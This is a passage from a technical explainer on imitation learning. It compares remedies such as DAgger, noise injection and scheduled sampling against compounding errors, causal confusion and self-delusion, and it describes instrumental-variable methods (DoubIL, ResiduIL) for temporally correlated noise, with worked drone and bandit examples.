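Exposure bias has no column because outside text it isn't a separate diagnosis. A robot's output affects its later input in two ways. It moves the robot, possibly to an unfamiliar place, which leads to compounding errors. It may also enter the input as a record of past actions, which can be a nuisance correlate, false evidence about a hidden variable, or an unfamiliar sequence. An unfamiliar sequence is also a form of drift, so exposure bias would add nothing to the explanation. The name is useful mainly for text, where there is no recorded right answer for a prefix that has gone wrong.

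### Which remedy fixes which

In the next table, "shown" means experiments support the entry, "proved" means a theorem or an exact calculation supports it, and "argued" means only reasoning supports it.

| Remedy | Compounding errors | Exposure bias in text | Causal confusion | Self-delusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More data | Yes, if the model can match the expert (proved) | Yes, as the fit becomes exact (proved) | Yes, if the data separate cause and correlate (shown) | No (shown) |
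| Larger model | Yes, if it can then match the expert (proved) | Yes, as the fit becomes exact (proved) | Only with varied data (argued) | No (proved) |
| Less history | No (shown) | No, text depends on its prefix (argued) | Yes, if the history was the correlate (shown) | Stops latching but not ignorance (proved) |
| Past-action regularisers | No (argued) | No (argued) | Partly (shown) | No (argued) |
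| Noise injection | Yes, near the expert's path (shown) | Partly (shown) | Not reliably (shown) | Partly (argued) |
| Scheduled sampling | No (argued) | Some gains (shown), but the wrong target (proved) | Possibly, for past actions (argued) | No (argued) |
| DAgger, informed expert | Yes, if mistakes are recoverable (proved) | Yes, where the right next step is known (shown) | Yes, but slowly (shown) | Yes, though an imitation gap can remain (shown) |
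| DAgger, uninformed labeller | Yes, if nothing important is hidden (shown) | Yes, on the same condition (argued) | Yes (shown) | Not reliably (argued) |
| On-policy distillation | Yes, for the same reason as DAgger (argued) | Yes, while the teacher can cope with the text (shown) | Only if the teacher isn't confused too (argued) | Only if the teacher knows what is missing (argued) |
| Inferring the hidden variable | No (argued) | No (argued) | No (argued) | Yes (shown) |
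| Reward-based training | Yes, if it matches the expert's rewards (proved) | Yes (shown) | Yes (shown) | Yes in theory (proved), less so in practice (shown) |

The two DAgger rows differ mainly in the last column. In the kart game and in the tasks where de Haan and colleagues added the previous action, the labels didn't depend on any hidden fact, so those results count for both rows. The difference matters for the robot without a microphone. If someone labels its runs from the camera footage alone and assumes that an operator stopped the robot for a reason, the label will be "wait", and the robot will learn the same false inference again.

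An uninformed labeller could also do better than an informed one. A labeller who remembers that the robot stopped by itself will put the chance of a vehicle at 20 per cent, and might tell the robot to edge forward and look round the bend. An operator with a microphone doesn't need to look and so would never recommend it, which means the informed labels leave an imitation gap.

The labeller in on-policy distillation is usually uninformed too. If a student model guesses "The author is Maxwell", a teacher trained on text by people who knew their authors will probably continue as if the guess were known to be correct. Training the student on its own text reduces exposure bias, but the teacher's labels still contain self-delusion.

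Scheduled sampling doesn't cure self-delusion. It puts the imitator's own actions into the history and keeps the labels of an informed expert, but the recorded results still belong to the expert's actions. Suppose we replace every recorded pull in the five-armed bandit with one that the imitator chose. The history may then show a failed pull of arm 3 when the expert had really pulled arm 1. The imitator would learn that a failure of arm 3 is no evidence about arm 3, and would keep its belief that arm 3 is best at 1/5. The right answer is 1/13, and ordinary cloning gives 1/3. The imitator would no longer latch, but it would never find the best arm.

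This weakness might help with the copycat problem. Replacing the previous action in the input makes it a worse predictor of the expert's next action, so the policy is less likely to learn to copy it. De Haan and colleagues tested a related idea, dropout, which randomly hides parts of the input during training. Dropout helped on MountainCar and Hopper, though much less than finding the right mask, and on only one of the three Atari games.

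In the CARLA tests of Wen and colleagues, the policies that drove worse with a history had all trained on demonstrations with added noise. This is the opposite of what we might expect, because noise should make the previous action less informative and so discourage copying.

Noise could, however, reduce self-delusion, because an expert's recorded actions reveal less about what it knows when some of them are random. The bandit expert pulls the best of five arms 90 per cent of the time, and is safe to clone only if the feedback is right more than 97 per cent of the time. If we replace half of its pulls with random ones but keep its intended pulls as labels, the best arm accounts for 55 per cent of the recorded pulls and each other arm for about 11 per cent. The best arm is then pulled only 4.9 times as often as each other arm, instead of 36 times. By the same kind of calculation as before,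 the feedback has to be right only about 88 per cent of the time. Experiments with noisier experts support this reasoning, but they didn't keep the intended actions as labels.

Inferring the hidden variable fixes self-delusion but not drift. Vuorio and colleagues suggest that this is why their method did slightly worse than DAgger on a task where a four-legged figure had to find a goal. A single noisy reading didn't show where the goal was, so the figure sometimes set off in the wrong direction. DAgger's expert had labelled such false starts, which probably made it easier for the figure to turn round.

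### Noise that neither the expert nor the imitator observes

The delivery robot could also wait too long for a reason that isn't one of the four failures. If its brakes sometimes stuck while the operators were steering, the recordings would contain long waits that nobody intended and that wouldn't be evidence of anything the operators knew.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of problem. Its main example is a pilot trying to fly a small drone straight in a persistent wind. The wind pushes the drone to the left and still affects its heading at the next step. In the recordings, being on the left is therefore associated with turning further left, although the pilot was trying to turn right. Noise that affects several successive actions in this way is called temporally correlated. It can also arise when a product's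 recorded price depends on both the seller's chosen margin and the cost of raw materials, or when an assistance system alters a user's commands.

In their model, the recorded action is

a_t = π*(s_t) + u_t + u_{t−1},

where π*(s_t) is what the expert intended and the u terms are random disturbances. The previous action also contained u_{t−1} and helped to produce the current situation s_t. So u_{t−1} is a confounder that affects both the imitator's input and its label.

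For example, let s_t be the drone's distance from its course in metres, with each action added to it to give the next distance. The pilot always tries to correct half of the deviation, so π*(s_t) = −0.5 s_t, and the disturbances are independent with a standard deviation of 1 metre. In the long run, the variance of s_t is 4, and its covariance with the noise in a_t is 1. Fitting a straight line to unlimited recordings then gives a slope of

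−0.5 + 1/4 = −0.25.

The cloned policy corrects only a quarter of each deviation. In the same wind, it is typically 2.8 metres off course, compared with 2 metres for the pilot. Yet its average squared error on held-out recordings is 1.75, while the pilot's true rule has an error of 2. Selecting by validation error would pick the worse policy because the recorded actions include the wind.

None of the changes in the four tests would help. The error remains with unlimited data, and the pilot had no information that the imitator lacks. Masking the position would leave the policy with nothing to steer by. The policy also goes wrong after histories that are common in the recordings. It does so even after a real handover from the pilot, unlike a self-deluded imitator. DAgger would work, because the pilot could say which correction they intended.

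### Using an earlier position to remove the noise

With recordings alone, we can use an instrumental variable, a tool from economics that dates back to the 1920s. An instrument for this problem must meet three conditions:

- It is independent of the noise that affects both the situation and the action.
- It helps to predict the current situation.
- It affects the action only through the current situation.

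The drone's position one step earlier meets all three. It came before the disturbances in a_t, but it influences where the drone is now. If we group the recordings by this earlier position, those disturbances average out to zero within each group. Differences between the groups' average actions therefore come only from the pilot's responses. In the example, the estimate is

E[s_{t−1} a_t] / E[s_{t−1} s_t] = −1.5 / 3 = −0.5,

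which is the pilot's rule. E means the average over all recordings.

Swamy and colleagues developed two versions for neural networks. DoubIL, which needs a simulator, works in three steps:

1. Clone the expert in the ordinary way.
2. Starting from each recorded situation, use this clone and the simulator to generate a new next situation.
3. Train a second policy to predict the recorded next action from the generated situation.

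The generated situations contain new random disturbances, unrelated to those in the recorded actions. ResiduIL doesn't need a simulator. It trains one network to predict, from the earlier situation, the difference between the recorded next action and the policy's, and it trains the policy until the network can no longer predict that difference.

In simulations with artificial noise, both methods matched the expert's intended actions more closely than cloning did on a lunar lander task, especially with little data. On tasks with a running figure and a four-legged figure, they clearly outperformed cloning and nearly matched the expert when they had enough data.

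The methods can also detect the noise, because the difference between the clone's action and the instrumental estimate at any position is the average noise there. In the drone example it is −0.25 s − (−0.5 s) = 0.25 s, or 1 metre when the drone is 4 metres off course. A large difference is a sign of this noise, but only if there are enough recordings for both estimates to be accurate.

Accuracy becomes harder to achieve when the noise lasts longer. If a gust affects ten successive actions, the instrument has to be a position from before the gust, which says less about where the drone is now. Swamy and colleagues prove that the loss in total reward is at most

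cκεT².

T is the length of the run, ε is the policy's error as measured through the instrument, c depends on the noise, and κ is larger for weaker instruments. In a simple linear problem, κ grew as the noise lasted longer. The bound grows with T², as it does for ordinary cloning, because correcting the labels adds no examples of recovering from mistakes.

An imitator may face this noise and a hidden variable at the same time. Shao and colleagues simulated their airline example, in which experts know about seasonal demand but not about changing operating costs. Each method learned from 40 recordings of 500 steps. Ordinary cloning did little better than choosing prices at random, and giving it a history hardly helped. ResiduIL removed much of the costs' effect but couldn't respond to the seasons. Shao and colleagues' method, designed for both problems, did best, but when the noise lasted 20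 steps it was barely better than ResiduIL, because history that old was little help in inferring current demand.

These methods assume that the noise is added to the intended action. In intensive care, one of Swamy and colleagues' examples, another illness may affect both a patient's symptoms and the treatment. Shao and colleagues warn that such effects in health care are typically not additive, so their method may not apply there. An engineer also has to know, or safely overestimate, how long the noise lasts. Statistical tests can provide indirect evidence, but the recordings generally can't confirm it.
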